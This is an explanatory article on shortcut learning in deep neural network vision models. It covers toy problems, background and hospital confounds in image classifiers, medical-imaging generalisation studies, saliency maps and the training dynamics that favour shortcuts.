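# Shortcut learning and the fragility of deep neural network vision models

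## What a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a neural network's tendency to solve a task using a rule its designers did not intend, one that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The standard case in computer vision is a network that labels photographs. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the network can score well by detecting grass, and the mistake stays hidden until the network is shown a cow somewhere else.

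Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Researchers had already discussed parts of the problem as "dataset bias", "covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to the questioner's posture.

Robert Geirhos did his doctoral research in Tübingen, Germany, and then joined Google DeepMind. According to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* (2023), he counts Felix Wichmann, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel as his most important advisers and collaborators. Wichmann's laboratory studies human perception through psychophysics, showing people carefully controlled images and recording their answers. That background explains why the Tübingen researchers often give the same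 images to people and to networks. The Brendel Lab now calls shortcut learning the core reason vision networks are so much more fragile than people.

### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which start at random values. In training, the network processes a labelled photograph, a loss function measures how far its output is from the label, and an optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over the whole collection of photographs, usually many times. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, which holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

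The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a single image it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. At *p* = 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, at *p* = 0.5 about 0.7, and at *p* = 0.99 about 0.01. The formula has no term for how the network arrived at *p*. A label such as "cow" applies to the whole photograph and doesn't mark which pixels show the animal.

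A network could reach a low loss by memorising its training photographs, so before training, researchers shuffle the collection and hold part of it back as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Because the split is random, the training and test images come from the same distribution. A test on the held-out images is called an i.i.d. test, short for "independent and identically distributed". An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, such as in the background or the position of the object.

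The stock example of the difference is a cow. It comes from the introduction to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service, gave to three photographs. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs illustrate the problem, but three are too few to give a failure rate. We also can't tell how low "cow" scored in the beach picture, because the fifth label still had a confidence of 0.97.

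Beery and colleagues did measure something close to it, with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days, where it got 19% wrong. At nine new locations in the same region, with the same species in roughly the same proportions, it got 41% wrong. Cropping every picture to a box around the animal brought the errors down to 8% and 20%, so the error rate still more than doubled from old locations to new ones. Scenery far from the animal therefore cannot be the whole explanation. (A box still contains some ground, and the lighting and the camera change with the location too.)

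### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to "more challenging testing conditions", such as those of the real world. A decision rule is any mapping from images to labels. They sort all decision rules into four nested sets to show where shortcuts fall, and illustrate the sets with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon.

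The outermost set contains every possible rule, and most of these are useless. For example, the rule "answer 'star' whenever the image contains a white pixel" fails even on the training images, because the moons have white pixels too.

Some decision rules label the training images correctly, but a subset of these do so only by overfitting, which means relying on accidents of the particular images in the training set. An extreme case would be a lookup table that stores each training image with its label. It would score perfectly on the training set but could not label a new image. The i.i.d. test, which uses new images drawn from the same distribution as the training set, is designed to detect such rules.

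The next set contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. Benchmarks ordinarily test no further. This set includes both the shortcuts and the innermost set, the intended solution, which keeps working when irrelevant conditions change.

Let *P* be the distribution that supplied the training images and *Q* a distribution in which something irrelevant has changed. A shortcut has a low error under *P* but a high error under *Q*, while the intended solution has a low error under both. This definition requires someone to decide which changes are irrelevant. In the version of their paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2020, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues require the intended solution to perform well on "all relevant" out-of-distribution tests, so their definition depends heavily on a similar judgment.

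### Stars and moons

In the training images of the toy problem, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger than the moons. At least three rules therefore pass the i.i.d. test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, and by location.

Jacobsen trained a three-layer fully connected network on these images. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer has a separate weight for every input, so each pixel of the image has its own weights. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. But it had learned to classify by location, so its accuracy fell to that of random guessing on images where location no longer matched the category.

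The location rule is not especially simple for a person to state, because it has to combine horizontal and vertical position. You can't classify an object if you know only that it is on the left, or only that it is at the top. But a network with separate weights for every pixel has direct access to where the white pixels are, and what it learns about a star in one corner does not carry over to the pixels of another.

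The i.i.d. test misses all this however large it is, because the shape rule and the location rule give the same answer on every image as long as stars and moons appear only in their usual corners. The training images have the same limitation. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis point out that shape and location are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to share the preference for shape that people bring to the task.

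Only an image on which the rules disagree can separate them, and each kind of change separates only some:

| Rule | i.i.d. test | Objects moved to other corners | Object sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | fails |
| Location | passes | fails | passes |

A network that counted pixels would score perfectly on the moved-objects test. Passing one out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that would fail that test.

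### Convolutional networks and location

A different architecture might have avoided the location rule. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, and many CNNs then pool the results, keeping only the average or the strongest response regardless of position. In principle, the output should not depend on where the object was. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added a footnote to their preprint saying that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design".

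That claim is too strong for ordinary CNNs. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that these networks use absolute location, which they get from the edges of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the border, so networks usually pad the image with zeros. A filter that copies every pixel one step up and to the left would move a white dot in the top left corner out of the image, but keep a dot in the bottom right corner. After pooling, the strongest response is zero for the first dot and nonzero for the second, so the network can tell the two positions apart. Stacking many layers extends this effect further into the image. A ResNet-18, a CNN of moderate size, could still distinguish the two positions 128 pixels from the border. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel ImageNet image is more than 112 pixels from the border.

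Kayhan and van Gemert also built a task much like the stars and moons. Each image showed a red block and a green block on black, and the label depended on which block was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. A four-layer CNN with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on test images that kept this arrangement and 8.4% on test images with the top and bottom positions swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was relying almost entirely on height.

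With enough padding for every filter weight to be applied to every pixel, the same network scored 89.7% on both tests. So a CNN can't take the shortcut if it is truly insensitive to location, but ordinary CNNs are not. Anyone choosing between the two networks by i.i.d. accuracy would have picked the wrong one, because the network that used the shortcut scored 99.8%.

The main text of the published version of "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" does not include the footnote. Geirhos and colleagues write there only that convolutions make location harder to use, which is correct.

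### Generalising in an unintended direction

The star-and-moon network did generalise to new images, but it had learned the wrong rule. It will label a moon in the top right corner "star", even in a picture it has never processed. Geirhos and colleagues call this a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", and they give examples from networks trained on photographs: an image-captioning network that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and classifiers that label an artificial pattern of brown curves "guitar" with high certainty. In both cases the network extends a category well beyond its training images, to things no person would include in it.

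Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because the rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were actually telling the paints apart by smell, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do it. The experimenters had taken success at the task as proof of colour vision, much as people take a high test score as proof that a network recognises objects.

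The rat story is thinly sourced. The paper cites no published experiment, only a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to Wichmann in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The same authors' article in The Gradient adds that the laboratory was at Oxford. Retellings have since overstated the story. In *When Models Take Shortcuts*, a popular summary, the rats "don't perceive colors at all", which is more than the paper claims.

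### Whose intention

Shape is the intended solution for the star-and-moon images because people classify such pictures by shape, not because anything in the images makes it correct. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution, the rule people expect, is "in the eye of the beholder." Such expectations are sometimes debatable. Kayhan and van Gemert show how to remove location from a CNN, but add that a network should use location where it truly separates the classes. Photographers, for example, tend to place sofas at the bottom of the frame and sky at the top.

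Nobody can write down the intended rule for real photographs. If someone could state exactly what makes an image an image of a cow, there would be no need to learn the rule from examples. Researchers therefore have to rely on o.o.d. tests instead of a definition. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should differ clearly from the training distribution, have a well-defined intended solution (which white noise, for example, lacks), and be difficult for most current models. The last requirement is useful for finding faults, but it makes scores on these tests a poor estimate of how often a network fails in ordinary use.

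In medicine or safety-critical work, the aim may be to do better than people rather than to agree with them. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) distinguish between using a network as a statistical tool and using it as a computational model of human vision. A tool for reading X-rays doesn't need to copy a radiologist's mistakes, but a model of human vision has to make the same mistakes people do, and it is a worse model to the extent that it correctly classifies images that people get wrong.

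## Shortcuts in image collections and how they are detected

A network can learn a shortcut only if its training images contain a regularity that predicts the label but that the designers didn't intend the network to use. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity. Some shortcut opportunities exist in the world itself, some come from how people gather images, and some are marks left by the camera or scanner.

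### Where shortcut opportunities come from

Cows graze, so most photographs of cows contain grass. Even a random sample of the world's cows would show a lot of grass, so this correlation can arise without any mistake in collecting the images. People rely on such regularities too. They react faster to an object in its usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but their answers change much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

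Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the world it should represent. Much of it comes from how the images are collected. Photographers tend to put a well-lit subject in the middle of the frame. Medical researchers often pool images from several hospitals, and if one hospital has sicker patients than another, anything in an image that identifies the hospital also predicts disease.

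Instruments and procedures leave traces in images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that networks have used in medical images, including the make of an MRI scanner, surgical markings on skin, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Networks can also use traces that people don't notice.

Collecting more images in the same way preserves all of these regularities and only makes estimates of them more precise. If 95% of cow photographs show grass, a collection of a thousand cow photographs has about fifty without grass and a collection of a million has about fifty thousand, but grass predicts "cow" equally well in both.

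### Animals at new locations

The camera traps of Beery and colleagues avoid the bias of a photographer's framing, because heat or motion triggers the camera. Another bias remains, because a fixed camera's pictures share nearly the same background and each location has its own mix of species. A network that identifies the location from its rocks and bushes can therefore make a good guess at the animal.

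The collection holds 57,868 images from 20 locations, sorted into 15 classes. At the ten training locations, the training images came from even days and the test images from odd days, so season and vegetation were the same in both. The error rate roughly doubled at new locations. Cameras often take several frames in a row, so Beery and colleagues also counted a whole sequence as correct if the network got any frame right. Even by this measure, the error on full images rose from 15% at old locations to 29% at new ones. In their most favourable comparison, the network needed about twenty times as many training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as at old ones.

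Because lighting and equipment change along with the location, isolating the background takes an experiment that changes the background and leaves the object alone.

### Objects on other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much a wrong background misleads a network. They used ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, and pasted each object onto a background from another photograph. In one version, the background came from the same class, so an insect appeared on another insect's background. In the other, it came from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures the effect of the wrong background.

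The same-class version is a control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Wrong backgrounds therefore account for only 6 of the 20 points lost between the untouched photographs and the random backgrounds, since the other 14 were lost even when the background came from the right class. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points across all the networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes.

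Backgrounds carry a lot of information. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the object removed, and these networks scored around 40 to 50% on ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 11%. They also searched through many backgrounds to find the worst one for each object, and for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. Because of this deliberate search, the figure is weak evidence of how often a network would fail on a background chosen at random.

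In the same experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested whether more data would help by training networks on subsets of the nine-class data that differed sixteenfold in size. Accuracy rose with size on every test, but the drop caused by a wrong background hardly changed. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine reduced that drop by only 2.3 points. Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds. They could not explain why, but left open that still more images, or images of other classes, might explain it. Their results suggest that more images of the same kind do little to reduce dependence on backgrounds, but don't rule out a benefit from a more varied collection.

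More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less. A network can therefore extract a cue well without relying on it heavily.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana University network. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained a CNN on combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new X-rays from all three sources.

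They scored the network by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The 0.931 is misleading. In the two training collections together, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. On test X-rays from a single hospital, where that ranking is useless, the network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. It did no worse on the Indiana X-rays than on those from either training hospital.

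Geirhos and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe this network as predicting pneumonia "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Its AUC of 0.805 within one hospital required information other than the hospital's identity, though part of that information could have come from other shortcuts.

Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and its appearance varied between hospitals, but the CNN didn't need it. When they divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

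A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did so. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
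|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on its home test, which is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this hurt its performance in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and each score in the last column is therefore uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

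Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another CNN distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one maker's images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they checked the images by hand afterwards.

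### Medical images in 2025 and 2026

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the move between hospitals with a CNN and a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and passes information between every pair. They trained both on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models mostly kept their ability to rank X-rays with a finding above those without it. The CNN's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that Stanford's labels also covered, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the ten findings that could be compared in Hanoi.

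The CNN's yes-or-no decisions transferred much less well. A network flags a disease when its score exceeds a threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues set the thresholds on NIH data. At those thresholds, the CNN caught 42% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 1 of 121 at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's oedema cases fairly well (AUC 0.83). Its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so new thresholds set on a local sample might recover many of the missed cases. Chapagai and colleagues did not test for any particular shortcut, so the shift could also come from differences in patients, equipment or labelling.

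Microscope slides present a similar problem. Pathologists now build classifiers on foundation models, large networks trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it examined strongly represent which medical centre a slide came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, they specifically confused slides from the same centre. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that differences in tissue staining are not the only cause, so standardising stains across laboratories may not be enough to fix the problem.

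### A procedure for finding shortcuts

To detect shortcuts, researchers first need to define the ability a test should measure, separately from the test itself. For example, networks that see only small patches of an image can score well on ImageNet, which was supposed to measure object recognition. Researchers must also decide which cues are legitimate, and they can get this wrong. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the hospital or scanner may correlate with how ill patients are, so making a network insensitive to them can remove useful information along with the shortcut.

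The next test is a baseline that cannot use the intended feature, such as the hospital-only rule. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) made another by covering the clinically relevant part of chest X-rays. Every CNN they trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, still scored above chance, whichever way they covered that part. In cancer pathology, the baseline can be something doctors already know, such as the tumour's grade. *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* (Technology Networks) describes a University of Warwick analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples, in which networks predicted biomarkers (molecular features of a tumour) with just over 80% accuracy in some tasks, compared with about 75% from grade alone.

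A high baseline score shows that a shortcut is available, but the full network may not use it. The network may also rely on a shortcut when the baseline scores poorly, because the baseline may lack the relevant cue. Masking an object can also leave information about its class. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects against plain black backgrounds scored about 23% on images with the object removed, apparently by using the size of the hole.

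Removing or swapping the suspected cue tests whether the network depends on it. The cleanest swaps change only that cue. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, pathologists scanned slides from the same tumours on three scanners. They built classifiers on different foundation models, trained them on images from one scanner and tested them on images from another. Accuracy dropped noticeably with several of the foundation models but stayed high with two, TITAN and UNI-v2. So a network that encodes the scanner does not necessarily fail when the scanner changes.

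Swaps test only the cues that someone has thought of, and they can introduce new ones, as the rough edges of the pasted objects did. Newer tools such as *RoentMod* modify chest X-rays with a generative model, which gives more natural images, but a generative model has learned correlations too. Xiao and colleagues avoided generative models for this reason, because they worried that one might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

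Testing a network on data from another source can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but many researchers skip this test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in only 18.8% of the studies it covered. When researchers do run it, performance sometimes drops only slightly. One chest CT network in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* went from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.90, and a prostate MRI system went from 0.95 to 0.91. But data from a new source can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors in every hospital treat a collapsed lung by draining the chest, so a network that detects drains could pass the test at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that it would then miss the patients who haven't been treated yet. Scores can also change between sources for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.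 The CNN's AUC was probably higher in Hanoi partly because the labels were better, since five radiologists agreed on each label there, while a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

To check whether a model relies on a cue like the drain, researchers can compare its performance on images with and without the cue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a CNN detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Someone has to record which images contain the cue, and small subgroups give noisy results. The groups may also differ in difficulty, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is probably easier to find with or without the drain.

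### What saliency maps miss

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Such maps seem to offer a quicker way to check for shortcuts, and some have exposed a network's reliance on metal tokens by highlighting the tokens. But people often mistake a sensible-looking map for evidence that the network is right.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a network's disease flag is more likely to be correct when its map concentrates strongly on the chest. On NIH images, the degree of concentration separated correct from false flags about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.48 for the CNN and 0.52 for the vision transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The distance between the network's score and its threshold did better, at about 0.65 for both. Adding the maps to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than about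 0.01 at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the CNN's detector worse.

For many CNNs, part of the reason is how they compute the class score. Their last step averages each feature over a grid of positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages. If *M*(*u*,*v*) is the evidence for a class at position (*u*,*v*) of a grid with *H* rows and *W* columns, *z* is the class score and *b* is a constant, then the sum of *M* over all positions equals *HW*(*z* − *b*). Grad-CAM, the usual map for these networks, is the positive part of *M*, so it shows where the evidence for the score lies but provides no independent evidence that the score is right. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map also highlights the chest.

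Maps are also poor at revealing cues that are spread across the whole image. If most regions of an X-ray identify the hospital, the lungs may too, and a network using the hospital's signature could produce a map that highlights the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues report results for only one way of summarising a map, and did not study how radiologists use maps in practice.

### When a new test is a good test

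These studies can be checked against Geirhos and colleagues' three conditions for a good o.o.d. test: a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and difficulty for current models. A shift may be invisible to people, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the old images from the new. The hospital classifier did this, and its near-perfect score confirms a clear shift between X-rays that show the same part of the body.

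The intended solution is less clear in the pneumonia study because the sources of its X-rays were labelled by different standards. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The same X-ray could therefore have different correct labels at different hospitals, and no network could match both. Pasting an object onto a new background avoids this problem, because the correct label for an insect doesn't change when it is placed on a fish's background.

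The score barely changed on the chest CT test, so the test is not difficult enough to count as a good out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, and a review limited to such tests would leave it out.

### Morgan's Canon for machine learning

The rats that smelled the paint show how easily success at a task suggests the wrong ability. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to machine learning: nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is enough to explain its success.

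The canon is fair only when the shortcut adequately explains the whole score, and finding one shortcut doesn't establish that. A rule that uses only the hospital explains most of an AUC of 0.931, but none of the 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where every image comes from the same hospital. A network given only the backgrounds of photographs reaches about 45% accuracy, compared with 96% on the full photographs, so the background can't explain all of its performance.

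Attributing a network's success to a shortcut is also unfair if the critic never specifies the shortcut. Some unknown cue could explain any success, so no experiment can refute the claim. The critic should name a cue and predict an image on which the network will fail.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. The CNN at Stanford appeared almost unable to detect oedema when judged by the cases it flagged, but it ranked the oedema cases well above most others, so the problem was the threshold for flagging a case. Images with pasted objects raise a similar difficulty. Their rough edges might confuse people too, so showing that a network falls short of human vision on these images requires testing people on them as well.

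Lastly, applying the canon requires knowing which processes are "lower". Morgan had a scale of psychological development in mind, but there is no agreed equivalent for networks. In the star-and-moon problem, for instance, the network easily learned a location rule that a person would find awkward. Geirhos and colleagues do not deny that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Their rule is most useful as a requirement to run one more experiment before claiming such an ability, though it does not predict the result.

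## Why training on labels favours shortcuts

The images in a collection determine which shortcuts are possible, but not which rule a network learns. A shape rule and a location rule fit the star-and-moon images equally well, and a photograph of a cow on grass shows the cow as clearly as the grass.

Training on labels favours shortcuts partly because it is discriminative, meaning the loss depends only on how well the network tells the classes apart. Any feature that separates the classes in the training images lowers the loss, and other facts about the object make no difference. A network can tell cows from fish without representing how many legs a cow has or how its head joins its body, whereas a network trained to generate pictures of cows would have to get both right. Geirhos and colleagues add that a discriminative learner does not learn what realistic examples look like, and they cite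 networks whose decisions depended on a single predictive pixel.

This argument shows that a network doesn't have to learn more than a shortcut, but not that it will learn the shortcut when an intended feature separates the classes just as well. Whether it does depends on how the weights change during training, which a very small example can show.

### The loss for two classes

Let the label *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the classifier output a single number *f*, whose sign is its answer. The margin is *m* = *yf*. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The probability given to the correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)), so the cross-entropy loss for one image is

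log(1 + exp(−*m*)).

An image's effect on the weights depends on the slope of this curve, whose size is 1/(1 + exp(*m*)). The slope is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 1.3% of its starting value. An image the classifier gets confidently right therefore has almost no further effect on training. For an image it gets confidently wrong, the slope approaches 1.

### Two features that always agree

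Suppose each image consists of two numbers, an intended feature with the value *y* and a shortcut with the value 3*y*. Both indicate the label perfectly, but the shortcut is larger, as a background might be if it covered more of the picture than the animal. A linear classifier multiplies the intended feature by a weight *a* and the shortcut by a weight *b*, then adds the results, so its margin is *a* + 3*b*. Both weights start at zero.

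Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The shortcut has a value of 3 and the intended feature has a value of 1, so each step adds three times as much to the shortcut's weight *b* as to the intended feature's weight *a*, and *b* grows to 3*a*. The classifier then multiplies *b* by 3 when it computes the output. The shortcut therefore contributes 3*b* = 9*a* to the margin and the intended feature contributes *a*, so the shortcut supplies 90% of the margin.

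| Training margin | Slope, relative to the start | Intended weight *a* | Shortcut weight *b* | Margin with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 0.3 | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 1 | 3 | −8 |

The last column is for test images on which the shortcut has the value −3*y*. The margin there is *a* − 3*b*, which is negative from the first step, so every answer is wrong. More training makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers. By the time the training margin reaches 5, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 98%.

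At that point the intended weight has almost stopped growing, at 0.5. Without the shortcut, the same number of small steps would have brought it to about 2.6. The shortcut reduced the loss so quickly that little gradient was left to increase the intended weight, though it never pushed that weight down.

Every image in this example changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, whatever the slope of the loss. Any loss that depends only on the margin, not just cross-entropy, would therefore give the same ratio. Further training would not change it, because the two features never disagree on an image.

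The result also depends on the choice of 3. If the intended feature were the larger one, it would supply nine tenths of the margin. The example shows that a classifier relies most on the feature that is easiest to use, but experiments are needed to find out whether shortcuts in real images tend to be easier to use than the intended features.

### A shortcut that is right 90% of the time

Now suppose the shortcut points to the wrong class in one image out of ten, while the intended feature is always right. In the first step, nine images push *b* up by 3 units and the tenth pushes it down by 3, for an average increase of 2.4. All ten push *a* up by 1. The first step therefore still raises *b* 2.4 times as much as *a*, even though the shortcut is the less reliable feature, and the classifier then misclassifies every image in which the shortcut points to the wrong class.

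With longer training, the ordinary images reach large margins and their slopes shrink, while the exceptions keep steep slopes because the classifier is getting them wrong. Once the slope for an exception is nine times the slope for an ordinary image, the two groups' effects on the shortcut weight cancel out and it stops growing. The intended weight keeps growing because both groups increase it. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's contribution to the margin peaks at about 1.8 after about 25 steps. After about a hundred steps, the intended feature's contribution exceeds the shortcut's, and the classifier is then right on every image, including those with the shortcut reversed. The shortcut's contribution eventually settles near 1.1, while the intended feature's contribution grows without limit.

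This agrees with a general theorem from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). When some linear rule can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. Here the smallest margin is *a* minus the size of 3*b*, which is largest when *b* = 0, so the max-margin classifier does not use the shortcut. But convergence can be very slow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that with a fixed step size the remaining discrepancy shrinks as 1/log(*t*) after *t* steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps.

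The max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut in this two-feature data, so Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* why classifiers use shortcuts in real photographs, where the shape of the object is perfectly informative. They trained a max-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added "background colour" that agreed with the class more often than not. When they reversed the colour in the test images, the classifier became steadily less accurate as the correlation between colour and class in training grew stronger.

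A network can keep relying on a shortcut partly because real images contain many other features, which it can use to fit the examples where the shortcut fails. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. Each example had a feature that always predicted the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large and right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier labelled every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

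The classifier had used the shortcut for the ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. Each exception has its own random pattern of 298 numbers. Adding that pattern to the weights raises the exception's own margin by about the number of noise columns (298), but moves any other example's margin by only about the square root of that number (17), in a random direction. Memorising a few exceptions this way can take smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, so under these conditions the max-margin classifier itself depends more on the shortcut. Longer training, which helps with two features, can therefore fail with 300.

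### Simplicity bias

The shortcut in these examples was easier to use because it was larger, but a shortcut can also be easier because it needs a simpler decision rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if the feature's positive values all belong to one class and its negative values to the other. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

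One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had a single one-piece feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled a feature by replacing its values with values from random examples, so that it no longer indicated the label. Scrambling the one-piece feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others at once didn't change the networks' answers or confidence. When Shah and colleagues removed the one-piece feature from the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the five-band features, which shows that they could learn those features.

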